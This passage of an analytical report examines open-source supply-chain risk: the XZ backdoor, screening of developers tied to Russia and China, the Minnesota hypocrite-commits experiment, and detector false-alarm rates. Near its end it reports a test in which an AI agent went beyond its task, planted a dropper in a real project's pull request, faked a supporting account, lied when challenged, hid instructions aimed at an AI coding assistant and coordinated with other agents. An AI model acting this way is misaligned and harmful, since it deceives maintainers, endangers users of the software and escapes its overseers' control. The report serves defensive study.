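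Once the backdoor was on the server, the holder of the private key could have run any command with administrator's rights, provided they could reach the server's SSH service over the network. They could then have copied the detector's weights and training data, stolen the credentials for other machines, or altered the vision library so that the detector missed certain vehicles. The commands would have run before any login, so the login records would have shown a failed attempt at most. If the server was on a classified network with no outside connection, an attacker could have reached it only from a machine they already controlled inside that network. A contractor's build server would have been easier to reach, and might have been more useful to an attacker because it could publish software.

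The backdoor would have been a greater threat to host computers than to the containers running on them. A container seldom runs its own SSH server, so a backdoored copy of liblzma inside one would normally have stayed inactive. In August 2025, researchers at the security company Binarly found at least 35 container images on the public site Docker Hub that still held the backdoor. Debian's developers declined to remove theirs, which they regard as historical records that nobody should run.

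Cleaning up would have taken a lot of work. Within hours of Freund's message, administrators could have found every affected server by checking its version of XZ Utils, but they could not have told which ones the attacker had entered. Debian reinstalled its build machines just because they might have been compromised. An armed force in the same position would have had to reinstall its servers, replace every credential stored on them, and decide whether it could still trust the models it had trained there.

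## fast-glob, easyjson and OpenVINO: the dispute over developers tied to Russia and China

Nobody has established which country Jia Tan worked from. In 2025 two American security firms, Hunted Labs and Strider Technologies, drew attention to developers who work openly and have visible ties to Russia or China. Both firms sell products that screen open-source projects for such ties. They singled out four packages, but nobody has reported malicious code in any of them.

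| Package | What it does | Whom the firm flagged | Military use the firm reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| easyjson | Converts data to and from JSON, a common text format, in programs written in Go | Developers at VK, a Russian internet company | Wide use in the Defense Department |
| fast-glob | Finds files whose names match a pattern | The only maintainer, who lives in Russia and works for the technology company Yandex | More than 30 Defense Department projects |
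| openvino-genai | Runs generative AI models on ordinary computers | More than 21% of contributors | None |
| treelib | Handles tree-shaped data in Python | The repository's owner, who works for Alibaba Cloud in China | None |

In the drone-video detector, easyjson would probably come with the container-management software, and fast-glob with the tools that build the web interface. Both would very likely be transitive dependencies. Of the four, only openvino-genai is AI software.

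### easyjson, a library that belongs to a Russian company

Hunted Labs published its findings on easyjson in April 2025. The firm was checking software used by the US government for components under foreign ownership or influence when its product Entercept automatically flagged easyjson, according to *Hunting for Malicious Threats in Open Source Code* by Red Cell Partners, an investor in Hunted Labs. Hunted Labs wrote that Moscow developers employed by VK appeared to own, maintain and control the package completely, in a post quoted in the forum thread *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can’t Live Without*. It added that Russian state-owned entities control VK and that a member of VK's leadership is under US and European sanctions. *How the Kremlin Turned Tech Whiz-Kid VK Into a Loss-Making State Corporation* (Kolomychenko, 2026) goes further and treats the company as an arm of the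 state.

VK has never hidden its ownership of easyjson. Anchore (2025), which sells tools for listing and scanning software components, points out that the project is hosted under the GitHub account of Mail.ru, another name for VK, and that the account's listed location is Russia.

The claim of complete control is only partly right. Red Cell reports that Russian contributors made more than 85% of the commits. The public ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *github.com/mailru/easyJson* lists 296 commits by 100 people, and its index of how widely the work is spread implies that the busiest contributor made less than 8% of them. Both counts can be correct if many of the hundred are Russian, but easyjson is clearly not the work of a few insiders. But commit counts do not measure control, because VK, through its account, decides which pull requests to accept and when to publish a release, whoever wrote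 the code.

Hunted Labs listed four ways a hostile owner could exploit that position: a backdoor, remote execution of code through the data that easyjson decodes, espionage, and a kill switch. The owner of any popular library could attempt most of these. The firm found no vulnerability, and Red Cell says nobody is describing easyjson as an active means of access. HeroDevs, which sells support for ageing open-source software, raised a concern about accidental flaws. The library bypasses some of Go's protections against memory errors to run faster, and it has had little recent maintenance, so a flaw could go unfixed for a long time, whatever the owner's nationality.

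### fast-glob, one publisher and 79 million downloads a week

In August 2025 Hunted Labs reported on fast-glob, whose maintainer it identified from his public GitHub profile and a website under the same user name. The firm counted more than 79 million weekly downloads and more than 5,000 public projects that use the package, according to a Register article excerpted in Slashdot's *Defense Department Reportedly Relies On Utility Written by Russian Dev*. Anonymous sources in Nextgov/FCW's *Report: Russia-based Yandex employee oversees open-source software approved for DOD use* (2025) linked the package to Iron Bank.

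Hunted Labs alerted the Defense Department's chief information officer about three weeks before publishing but did not contact the maintainer. It found no tie between him and any hostile group. He told Nextgov/FCW that he had maintained fast-glob for more than seven years, starting before he joined Yandex, and that it had never been part of his job there. He also said that nobody had ever asked him to make hidden changes, which outsiders cannot verify, though nothing contradicts it.

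The finding shows that one person in Russia can publish new code to a great many machines, some of them in military projects. The count of 30 projects does not indicate what those projects do, or whether fast-glob runs in the finished product or only on the computers that build it. An attack on a build computer would still be serious.

Hunted Labs recommended that fast-glob's maintainer add other maintainers. In spring 2026 getcommit.dev's *npm package trust score* still showed that only one account could publish the package, although the project had 28 contributors on GitHub and 140 million downloads a week. The latest release was 494 days old and predated the Hunted Labs report, so a single review would have covered the code received by everyone who had installed the newest version since then. If the maintainer were coerced, the danger would come from the next release. A programme can reduce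 that risk by staying on one version and reviewing any new one before adopting it.

### OpenVINO and treelib: judging contributors by their careers

Strider's *Lying in wait* (2025) describes a tool that connects contributors' accounts to their employers and universities. The tool scores each flagged contributor from one to four for links to organisations that Strider considers high-risk. Over 21% of openvino-genai's more than 100 contributors had some such link. Strider does not break that figure down by score. It also does not give the share for any comparable AI library, so readers cannot tell whether 21% is unusual.

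Two contributors had the highest score, and Strider calls both of them maintainers. One made 55 commits and 18 code reviews, and worked on the automation that builds, tests and releases the software. The other made 42 commits and 36 reviews. If Strider is right about the first contributor's access to the release automation, that access matters a great deal.

The scores are based on the two contributors' pasts. One had worked for a company that makes equipment for Russia's communications surveillance system, and the other for a security company that the US government sanctioned in 2021 for supporting Russian state hackers. Both had studied at a state university in Nizhny Novgorod that does research for the defence ministry. Strider lists only their former employers and does not say where either lives or works now.

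Intel runs OpenVINO, so the two developers may have been its employees. This is plausible because Intel had a large engineering centre in Nizhny Novgorod until it suspended business in Russia in 2022, and companies tend to give release automation to their own staff. Strider never mentions Intel, however, and no public evidence seems to settle the question. If they were employees, Intel knew who they were and could supervise them, whereas in the XZ case a tired volunteer handed authority to a stranger.

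Strider also traced openvino-genai through up to three levels of dependency and found it in 62 other projects, including Hugging Face's widely used transformers library. Strider does not say whether those projects need the package or offer it as an option.

According to Strider, the owner of treelib has worked for Alibaba Cloud since 2022 and is also listed as a researcher at a state-backed Chinese organisation that courts open-source communities. Strider counted 154 contributions by him and about 878,000 downloads in a month. It also cites his doctorate from a university with military research ties and his research funding from Huawei, but many Chinese computer scientists could be flagged on similar grounds. His current job is more relevant, partly because Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the government.

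Strider did not specify its sources or methods, as Defense One's *Malicious states are working to weaponize open-source software* notes, though Strider invites readers to ask for the sources by email. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether each account belongs to the person whose career Strider describes. Defense One overstates Strider's findings by referring to "malicious users", since Strider had not shown that the developers were malicious. The article also confuses Russia's Federal Protective Service, a client of one developer's former employer, with the American agency of the same name.

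Strider argues more broadly that hostile states have infiltrated open source, but most of the incidents in its introduction are not examples of infiltration. They include Log4Shell, a flaw that state hackers exploited after its discovery, and the use of an open-source networking program as a hacking tool. Only XZ Utils involved a contributor who had won a project's trust. Strider attributes that attack to a nation-state group, though nobody has proved this.

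### Compulsion and the missing second reviewer

People who worry about these packages argue that a state can compel an honest developer, and they rarely claim that the developers are spies. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, told Nextgov/FCW that the maintainer of fast-glob "might be totally fine", but that living in Russia subjects him to laws he cannot control. Hunted Labs adds that the maintainer is more likely than most people to meet officers of the Federal Security Service, and so is more open to coercion. Barnes is now a president at Red Cell Partners, so he has an interest in the matter, but his argument does not depend on Hunted Labs' product.

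A coerced maintainer would be a formidable attacker because he would publish through his own account, with valid credentials and a record of years of good work. If he worked alone, nobody else would have to approve the change. Hunted Labs' co-founder told Nextgov/FCW that depending on a sole maintainer would be extremely risky even without the geopolitics. Reliance on one maintainer and exposure to state pressure make each other worse, because a state that wants to misuse the project needs only that person to comply.

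Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, took up the argument in a letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on 17 December 2025. Cotton (2025) cited XZ Utils, fast-glob, and an index that placed Alibaba and Huawei among the world's 20 largest contributors to open source. He argued that Chinese law can force companies to help the Communist Party, and pointed to a July 2025 directive from the defense secretary against software vulnerable to hostile foreign influence. Cotton wanted the government to improve its ability to trace the origins of open-source software and foreign influence on it, and to track contributions from developers in adversary nations, but he did not propose a ban.

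Cotton's evidence is weaker than his description of the threat. He writes that, according to reports, state-sponsored developers have begun to insert malicious code into widely used projects. His only example is XZ, and nobody knows who planted the code there; fast-glob contains no malicious code. The ranking of companies measures how much code they contribute, most of which other people review before accepting it. A commentary in CyberScoop makes a similar point about Huawei, which it ranks among the 15 largest contributors to Kubernetes, the container-management system that the Air Force runs in fighter jets. But Kubernetes has many maintainers, so Huawei has far less control over it than one person has over fast-glob.

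Cairncross's office did not immediately respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked about the letter, and no public reply seems to have followed. He spoke about open source in August 2026, but to promote American open-source AI abroad, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). In November he was leaving the government, having lost favour in clashes with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, was expected to replace him in an acting role. Hunted Labs had alerted her office to fast-glob.

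### Nationality as a poor guide

Critics reply that nationality predicts very little. The most direct evidence comes from Lawfare's *Should Uncle Sam Worry About ‘Foreign’ Open-Source Software?*, which draws on a study of past supply-chain compromises and finds none that knowing a developer's location would have prevented.

Critics also point out that a competent attacker would hide. Josh (2025), writing on the site Open Source Security, argues that Russian intelligence would hardly put a backdoor in a package openly owned by a man in Russia, and would instead invent someone like Jia Tan. Anchore adds that developers report their own locations and can easily disguise their internet addresses. When it looked up the owners of several popular JavaScript projects, only one, React, gave a real location. Most entries in a government register of developers in adversary nations would therefore read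 "unknown", and the Russians and Chinese on it would mainly be people who had disclosed their locations.

Some readers of the Slashdot story objected that American and British law can compel developers too. This is a fair objection, since coercion is not unique to Russia and China. But the objection matters less to the Pentagon, which has less reason to fear an American court order than a Russian one.

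Josh considers overwork and isolation the real weakness, and cites figures to show how common isolation is. A catalogue of 11.8 million open-source projects listed about 7 million with one maintainer and gave no number for another 4 million, so roughly nine in ten projects with a known number depend on one person. Sole maintainers are less common among popular packages, but about half of the roughly 13,000 npm packages with over a million downloads a month still have only one. Many of these people maintain several packages, so one compromised account can affect more than one project.

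These numbers make fast-glob look ordinary, but it could still be unsafe. If half of the most popular packages have the same weakness, the Defense Department's problem is much larger than one developer in Russia, and replacing fast-glob would do little to solve it.

### The Linux removals

The best-known example of exclusion is in the Linux kernel, whose leaders announced in October 2024 that they had removed several Russian maintainers, according to CyberScoop. HeroDevs puts the number at 11, though it wrongly dates the removal to 2022. The leaders cited legal compliance. Kernel developers later explained that the rule applied to people whose employers were under US sanctions, not to Russians in general.

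People overlooked that distinction in the argument that followed. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, told critics that he was Finnish and could hardly be expected to support Russian aggression. Participants in the thread *The Russian Open Source Project That We Can’t Live Without* were still angry about it the following year. One of them described the treatment of a removed developer who had written 518 patches and reviewed another 253. Russia's digital ministry talked about building a separate Linux community. Early in 2025 the Linux Foundation, which supports the kernel's development, advised open-source projects to take account of international sanctions.

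The kernel lost experienced reviewers, which harmed its security. The security benefit of removing them is much less clear, since nobody accused the removed maintainers of planting malicious code and the code they had already written stayed in the kernel. The removals are also a poor test of whether excluding developers improves security, because their purpose was to comply with the law.

### What a flag is worth

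Both sides make claims about probability that a little arithmetic can sharpen. Let H mean that a contributor is hostile and F that a screening tool flags them. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | F) / P(H) = P(F | H) / P(F)

The left side is the probability that a flagged contributor is hostile, divided by the probability that an average contributor is. Strider flagged about 21% of contributors to openvino-genai, so P(F) is about 0.21. If its tool would flag half of all hostile contributors, a flagged contributor would be 0.5 / 0.21, or about 2.4, times as likely as average to be hostile. If one contributor in 10,000 is hostile, then about one flagged contributor in 4,200 would be.

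If hostile contributors hide their ties so well that the tool flags only 21% of them, the same rate as for contributors overall, a flag carries no information about who is hostile. If they hide their ties even better, a flag becomes slight evidence that a contributor is not hostile. A narrower screen that flagged 2% of all contributors and caught 10% of the hostile ones would be more useful, because a flagged person would be five times as likely as average to be hostile. Strider has not published the share of hostile contributors that its tool would catch, so its scores are not yet strong evidence.

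The calculation concerns people who are already hostile when they join. Some critics say that Russia would never use an openly Russian package because attackers conceal their origins. That objection addresses infiltration, but it does not apply to a maintainer whom a state coerces later, since he had no reason to hide where he lived when he joined.

If Russia forced a maintainer to plant code, the attack would be easy to trace to Russia and would probably work only once. An intelligence service might accept those drawbacks in a war, when deniability matters less. It could also steal the account of a maintainer in any country. The legal power to compel maintainers exists, but nobody has documented a state forcing an open-source maintainer to plant code, so the danger remains conjecture.

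A state's power to compel developers depends on where they live, where their families live and who employs them. Nationality is a poor substitute for any of these. Hunted Labs' findings therefore deserve more attention than Strider's on openvino-genai, because the fast-glob maintainer lives in Russia and VK is a Russian company. The Russian state may be unable to compel a Russian engineer who has moved abroad and left a sanctioned employer, but Strider's tool could still give that engineer the top score.

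Lawfare's finding also needs caution because it covers only detected compromises. Even if researchers examined 100 compromises and found that location would have helped in none, the true share of compromises where it would help could still be as high as about 3%.

### Why a second maintainer is not enough

Stolen accounts have caused far more proven harm than coerced maintainers. On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a JavaScript package with about 127 million downloads a week, and published a version that stole credentials. The attack did not depend on the maintainer's home country. According to the security company Phoenix Security, the same malicious code appeared in packages from nine unrelated organisations within about half an hour, and trackers counted well over a thousand malicious versions by the end of the day.

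Cases like this support the critics' emphasis on sole maintainers, but the usual remedy of adding maintainers has its own risks. In XZ Utils, the second maintainer was the attacker. Adding publishers also gives thieves more accounts to steal. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and thefts are independent, the chance that a thief can release a bad version is 1% with one publisher. With three publishers who can each act alone, it rises to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. If every release needs approval from two of the three, it falls to about 0.03%.

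Requiring two people to approve each release would also protect against compulsion, because a state would have to control both. A second maintainer therefore helps mainly when nobody can publish alone. The two should also live in different countries and work for different employers, so information about where maintainers live is useful here. easyjson has 100 committers but one corporate owner, VK, so giving another VK employee the right to approve releases would add little protection against the Russian state.

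### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Lists of developers considered risky cannot settle the argument because they don't record attacks. Researchers would need to compare a large set of packages known to have been compromised with similar packages that had not been. For each package, they would record the number of downloads, the number of people who could publish without anyone else's approval, and each of those people's country and employer. If packages with publishers in Russia or China were compromised no more often than others of the same size and structure, the case for tracking location would be much weaker. If the number of publishers made no difference either, that would cast doubt on the critics' own explanation of the risk.

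Screening firms could agree to a simpler test. An outside laboratory would give them the records of accounts that later turned out to be malicious, mixed with those of thousands of ordinary accounts. The records would show only the activity visible before each malicious account was exposed. The share of malicious accounts that the firms' tools flagged would be the missing number in the calculation above. Jia Tan's account would be an obvious one to include.

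Compulsion is harder to study because it leaves few public traces and may not have happened yet. Court records, or testimony from developers who have left Russia or China, could show whether officials have asked maintainers for changes or access. One well-documented request would strengthen Hunted Labs' case considerably, but a lack of reports would weaken it only slightly, since developers who complied would have good reason to keep quiet.

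## Linux kernel patches and an AI agent's pull request: whether reviewers notice

Requiring two people to approve each release protects a project only if the second person can recognise a harmful change. The reviewer of a pull request sees the code, a short description and an account name, and cannot tell from these what the author intended.

### A flaw with an innocent explanation

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, counts how many parts of the system are using an object such as a network device, and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. A programmer once noticed that a function failed to lower the count after an error, and added a line to do so. The repair looked correct, but after the same error another function also used and freed some of the object's memory, so the kernel could now use memory it had already freed. Programmers call this a use-after-free,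 and attackers can sometimes exploit one to take over a machine. Wu and Lu, in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, treat the repair as an honest mistake and report that the flaw stayed in the kernel for five years.

A spy could have written the same line. If a reviewer had objected, the spy could have thanked them and sent a corrected version, as an honest contributor would, or apologised for the slip if somebody had found the flaw years later. The Defense Science Board worried about this kind of deniability in 2007. The Underhanded C Contest often asked entrants to write programs with security holes that would pass for accidents, according to *Retour sur l'affaire des « patchs hypocrites » de l'Université du Minnesota* (gouttegd, 2022), a history of the best-known experiment on the subject.

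Many kernel developers think a contributor's intentions are irrelevant. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, told Wu this in an August 2020 exchange that gouttegd reproduces. He wrote that all contributors make mistakes, and that he had probably introduced more bugs than many of them, so reviewers should check every patch with the same care. Kernel developers use "trust" to mean confidence that a colleague will be around to repair the damage when a patch turns out to be wrong. Jia Tan, who answered complaints about XZ within days, would have met that standard.

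Kroah-Hartman is right that a check which stops accidental flaws will also stop some sabotage. But an attacker, unlike a programmer who makes a mistake, can choose the kind of flaw that reviewers usually miss. The attacker also knows about the flaw from the first day and can send another patch if the first one fails.

### How many eyes?

Defenders of open source often quote the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim from the 1990s, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Raymond was writing mainly about problems that testers and users run into. When a program crashes, somebody reports it, and one of thousands of developers recognises the cause. The XZ backdoor was discovered in roughly this way, because it slowed down logins. If a planted flaw does nothing until its author uses it, users have nothing to report, so somebody has to find it by reading or testing the code.

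Fewer people read new code than the maxim suggests. Contributors copy each kernel patch to a public mailing list, but Wu and Lu observe that usually only the key maintainers respond. They also cite a study of the kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4, in which files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have vulnerabilities as other files. The extra developers may not have caused the flaws, since files that many people change tend to be large and complicated, and changing a file is different from reviewing it. But the study doesn't support the idea that having many developers work on a file keeps it safe.

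### The hypocrite-commits study

Wu was a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Lu was the professor supervising Wu's thesis. In August 2020 they tested whether kernel maintainers would notice planted flaws. They used the term "hypocrite commits" for small patches that fix a minor problem while creating a serious one.

The two researchers built tools to search the kernel for places where one small change would supply the remaining conditions for a use-after-free. They picked three and wrote a patch of fewer than five lines for each. They planned to send the patches under false names. As soon as a maintainer approved one, they would point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct fix. In their paper, they presented the experiment as proof that the method was practical, and said that in all three cases the maintainers had confirmed they would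 not go ahead with the bad patch.

The mailing-list archives show otherwise. In April 2021, under pressure from the kernel community, the researchers disclosed which patches were theirs. They had sent five, from two accounts. The table combines gouttegd's history with a report by LWN, a Linux news site, which destinyland excerpted in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*.

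| Sent, August 2020 | Name on the account | Stated purpose | What the patch was | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | James Bond | Fix a memory leak | An ordinary repair, sent from the wrong account | Nobody replied |
| 9th | James Bond | Fix a memory leak | A planted flaw | A developer rejected it the next day because there was no leak to fix |
| 20th | George Acosta | Correct a usage count | A planted flaw | A developer rejected it the same day because the repair was wrong |
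| 20th | George Acosta | Record an error message | Harmless, because the researchers had failed to create a flaw | A maintainer accepted it a week later |
| 21st | James Bond | Correct a usage count | A planted flaw | A developer suggested a better approach, and the sender then called the patch unnecessary |

Maintainers therefore accepted none of the three patches that contained a working flaw. The one patch they accepted was sound, and gouttegd reports that it entered a maintainer's development branch. Yet Wu and Lu (2020) had assured critics in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that none of their test patches had reached any branch of Linux.

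The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a group of senior kernel developers, investigated and concluded that all the invalid patches "were caught, or ignored" and that the review process had worked as intended, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* (2021). The planted flaws did stay out of the kernel, but the board's verdict is generous to the reviewers, because a reviewer can ignore a patch without noticing what is wrong with it. LWN found that maintainers sometimes rejected the bad patches for reasons other than the planted bug. The patch of 9 August failed because the leak it claimed to fix did not exist, and it is hard to know how it would have fared otherwise.

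### How little three patches prove

Derek Jones, who writes the software-research blog *The Shape of Code*, objected that three patches are too few for meaningful statistics. If reviewers accept each deliberately flawed patch with probability p, and each decision is independent, they will reject three in a row with probability (1 − p)³. This is still 5% when p is 63%. Three rejections are therefore compatible with reviewers letting through anywhere from none to more than half of such patches.

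The experiment gives even less support to the researchers' claim that planting flaws is practical, since they never got a flaw accepted. The organisers of the conference that had taken the paper later called its evidence inconclusive and its description of the patches misleading in places. gouttegd goes further and calls the paper fraudulent for hiding the failure and leaving out the details readers needed to find the patches.

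The paper's data on past patches are more useful. Wu and Lu collected 138 kernel vulnerabilities with CVE numbers that had come from patches of fewer than 30 lines, about a tenth of all those they examined. They did not attribute any of these to malice. They then estimated how often maintainers catch a patch that introduces a use-after-free:

catch rate = caught / (caught + missed)

Reviewers caught an estimated 56.6% of ordinary flaws between 2015 and 2020, and 19.4% of flaws that depended on pieces of code running at the same time. The true rates are probably lower, because the formula leaves out missed flaws that nobody has discovered yet. gouttegd doubts the numbers altogether, because the researchers had misdescribed their experiment and did not publish the list of patches.

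If reviewers catch roughly 56.6% of flawed patches, they would stop three out of three about 18% of the time, so stopping all three in August 2020 would have been lucky but unremarkable. An attacker who sent five flawed patches would have a 94% chance of getting at least one accepted. This assumes that reviewers judge each patch independently and don't become suspicious after the first few rejections. They might not become suspicious, since honest newcomers also send bad patches.

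LWN reader dsommers (2021), in *An update on the UMN affair*, welcomed the research as a step towards detecting such attempts. Al Viro, a kernel developer, asked in reply what recognisable feature a malicious plan was supposed to give a patch. Viro thought research on what leads to careless review would be very valuable but would need valid statistics and decently sized datasets. To measure an acceptance rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, researchers would need to send about 100 patches. The kernel community was furious about five fake patches, and 100 would take up a great deal of volunteers' time.

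### Consent, a ban and an audit

The anger began in November 2020, when Lu announced the paper on Twitter. Critics said the researchers had experimented on the maintainers without their consent. The researchers replied that they were studying a process rather than people. They had not asked the university's ethics board beforehand, and when they did ask, it decided the work was not research on human subjects. Four security specialists wrote to the conference organisers to object and got no answer.

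Wu and Lu said they could not have asked for permission because that would have put the maintainers on their guard. Some readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) thought the outrage was excessive and compared the study to the fake phishing emails that employers send to staff. Others replied that someone senior authorises those emails and that employees have normally agreed to terms that allow them. A few community leaders could likewise have approved the kernel test without warning the reviewers, and Wu and Lu (2021) conceded in the letter withdrawing their paper that they should have gone to the leaders first. Even that would have fallen short of asking each person who took part.

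The dispute became a crisis because of a different set of patches. On 6 April 2021 Aditya Pakki, another doctoral student in Lu's group, sent the kernel developers several repairs for bugs that an automated tool had reported. Kroah-Hartman accused Pakki of knowingly sending bad code, and another developer looked at four of Pakki's earlier patches and said that three of them added security holes. On 21 April Kroah-Hartman announced a ban on all contributions from the university and proposed removing 190 of its earlier patches. The advisory board said the next day that the recent patches appeared to have been sent in good faith. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) said that they were sent in good faith but were superfluous and of poor quality.

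Experienced reviewers treated planted flaws as a newcomer's ordinary errors in 2020, then mistook a student's ordinary errors for sabotage in 2021. The second mistake is understandable after the first, but it supports Viro's point that reviewers cannot tell from a patch whether its author meant harm.

The ban applied to the university's email addresses, but the hypocrite commits had come from Gmail accounts, so it would not have stopped anyone from repeating the experiment. gouttegd thinks the ban was mainly a message to other researchers. If so, the message worked quickly, because the university suspended the research the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that, to trust the university again, the board wanted the department to find an experienced developer to improve its patches before they reached the kernel community, and to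 examine proposed research projects more thoroughly. In March 2022 the kernel project published guidelines for researchers.

Meanwhile, more than 80 developers reviewed 435 earlier commits from the university, according to Sharma in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*. They found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Later commits had already repaired another 25, and 12 no longer mattered. Nine were older than the research group, and the last one's author had asked for it to be removed. The developers found honest mistakes but no further sabotage.

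gouttegd went through the board's full list, counted 442 commits, and found that 78 of them, or about 18%, had been faulty when the maintainers accepted them. gouttegd infers that maintainers stop 82% of bad patches, but this does not follow. The audit covered only accepted patches, so it cannot show how many bad ones the maintainers had turned away. It does show that honest contributors got dozens of faulty patches past review, which suggests that a careful attacker could do the same.

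### An AI agent's pull request

In July 2026 an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent was taking a test set by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, but the project had nothing to do with the test. The agent argued back, whereas the sender of the Minnesota patches gave way when a reviewer objected.

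AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests of seven models on two cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, switched off. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a configuration error gave the agent the wrong instructions, which made the task seem impossible within its intended limits. AISI thinks this may have pushed agents towards more extreme methods, but some behaved the same way with the right instructions.

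In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns against comparing the models by their action counts, because AISI has not established that it tested them under matching conditions. Most of the actions also belonged to one connected effort by a single agent.

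That agent, running Mythos 5, had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. A coincidence of names led it to two developers who had no link to AISI. It wrongly concluded that one developer's software would update itself on a machine inside the simulated network, so that corrupting the software would let it take over the machine. It spent 34 hours trying. Its pull request to the project, myNetwork, contained a working bug fix and a hidden dropper, a small program that installs other malware. If the maintainer had merged the pull request, the dropper could have infected other developers of myNetwork and anyone who later downloaded the installers.

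Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, read the change and warned the maintainer. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the agent concealed its identity and altered the evidence once Demir had challenged it. It claimed to have left the malicious code in by accident after private testing, an excuse a human saboteur could also have used. The agent used a second account to pose as a user who had reviewed the change and approved of it. Demir did not know he was arguing with a machine, and the two accounts made him doubt his judgement. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help him examine it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer refused the pull request.

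AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute has found no resulting harm. It cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and the agent's written reasoning gives conflicting evidence. Whether the models had broken the rules or found loopholes in them made little difference to the maintainer of myNetwork, but Schneier, who read the published instructions, thought they had found loopholes (*More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*).

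AISI says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Demir was a passer-by who happened to read the change carefully, and the next project may or may not have someone like him. The case counts in favour of the "many eyes" argument for open source, because a stranger could read the code and comment on it. It also shows how easily faked support can weaken that protection, since for a while two voices on one side outweighed one on the other.

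### Cheaper patience

The XZ Utils attacker used most of the same methods as the agent, but spent more than two years on a single project. The agent invented its identities, wrote its bug fix and kept up its argument in less than two days, without a person directing each step. Anyone who can run one such agent can run many, each with its own history of contributions.

One agent in AISI's test left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them.

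No AI agent is publicly known to have done what Jia Tan did and become a maintainer after a long period of honest work. The agent in July had no reputation in the project and was caught. But current models can easily write small, useful patches, and a program does not get bored or need a salary. A state that wanted 100 patient contributors would once have needed to recruit and supervise 100 skilled programmers. It could now try with far fewer, although there is no public evidence that any state has.

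The same technology makes more work for reviewers even when nobody means harm. In 2021, one student using an automated bug-finding tool exhausted the kernel developers' patience with a handful of weak patches.

### False alarms and rare attacks

People can't read every change carefully, so they may use an automated detector to flag suspicious ones. Because malicious changes are very rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose developers make a million changes, 10 of them malicious, and a detector catches 99% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On average, it will catch 9.9 of the 10 malicious changes and flag about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be real.

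In general, if b is the share of changes that are malicious, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless changes that it wrongly flags, then

P(malicious | alarm) = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

When b is tiny, the result depends mostly on f, so raising s from 99% to 100% would hardly matter. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless change in 100,000. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 alarms would take 2,500 hours to check, which is more than a year's work for one person. Someone who has dismissed 900 false alarms in a row may well dismiss the real one too.

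Tests of detectors can hide this problem. If half of the samples are malicious, 99% of the same detector's alarms will be correct. Anyone comparing tools should therefore check the false-alarm rate on ordinary code as well as the share of alarms that were correct in the test.

For the million changes, the table uses the error rates that Kokkonis and his colleagues measured for Lily, their backdoor-finding tool. Lily wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. The last row assumes that the changes go out in 10,000 releases of 100 changes each, with each of the 10 malicious changes in a different release.

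| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, checking every change | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Lily, checking every commit | 9 | 2,000 | 1 in 220 |
| Lily, checking every release | 8.3 | 430 | 1 in 53 |

Lily makes more mistakes per release than per commit, but there are far fewer releases, so checking releases instead of commits would give its users about a fifth as many alarms. They would learn of an attack later, but still before installing the release if they waited for the result.

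A second check on the flagged changes would help even more. If a second detector with the same 99% and 1% rates checked the 10,000 alarms in the invented example, and its errors were independent of the first's, about 100 false alarms would remain and roughly one alarm in 11 would be real. Real detectors' errors are unlikely to be so independent, because strange but harmless code tends to set off false alarms in all of them.

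The measured rates also apply only to the kinds of attack that the tests included. Lily checks for unusual requests to the operating system, so it would probably miss a planted memory error like the Minnesota ones, which does nothing unusual until somebody exploits it. Foreman's two correct warnings about XZ cannot establish an error rate, because they concern a single known attack. Other AI systems that search for accidental flaws may be better at catching deniable sabotage, because their searches don't depend on whether the author intended the flaw.

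Attackers can also target an AI reviewer directly. During its campaign, the AISI agent filed a bug report containing hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant. Demir found those instructions too. A project that let an AI model approve changes without human review would need to know both how often the model misses bad code and how often such instructions succeed.

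## PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM: hijacked releases of AI libraries

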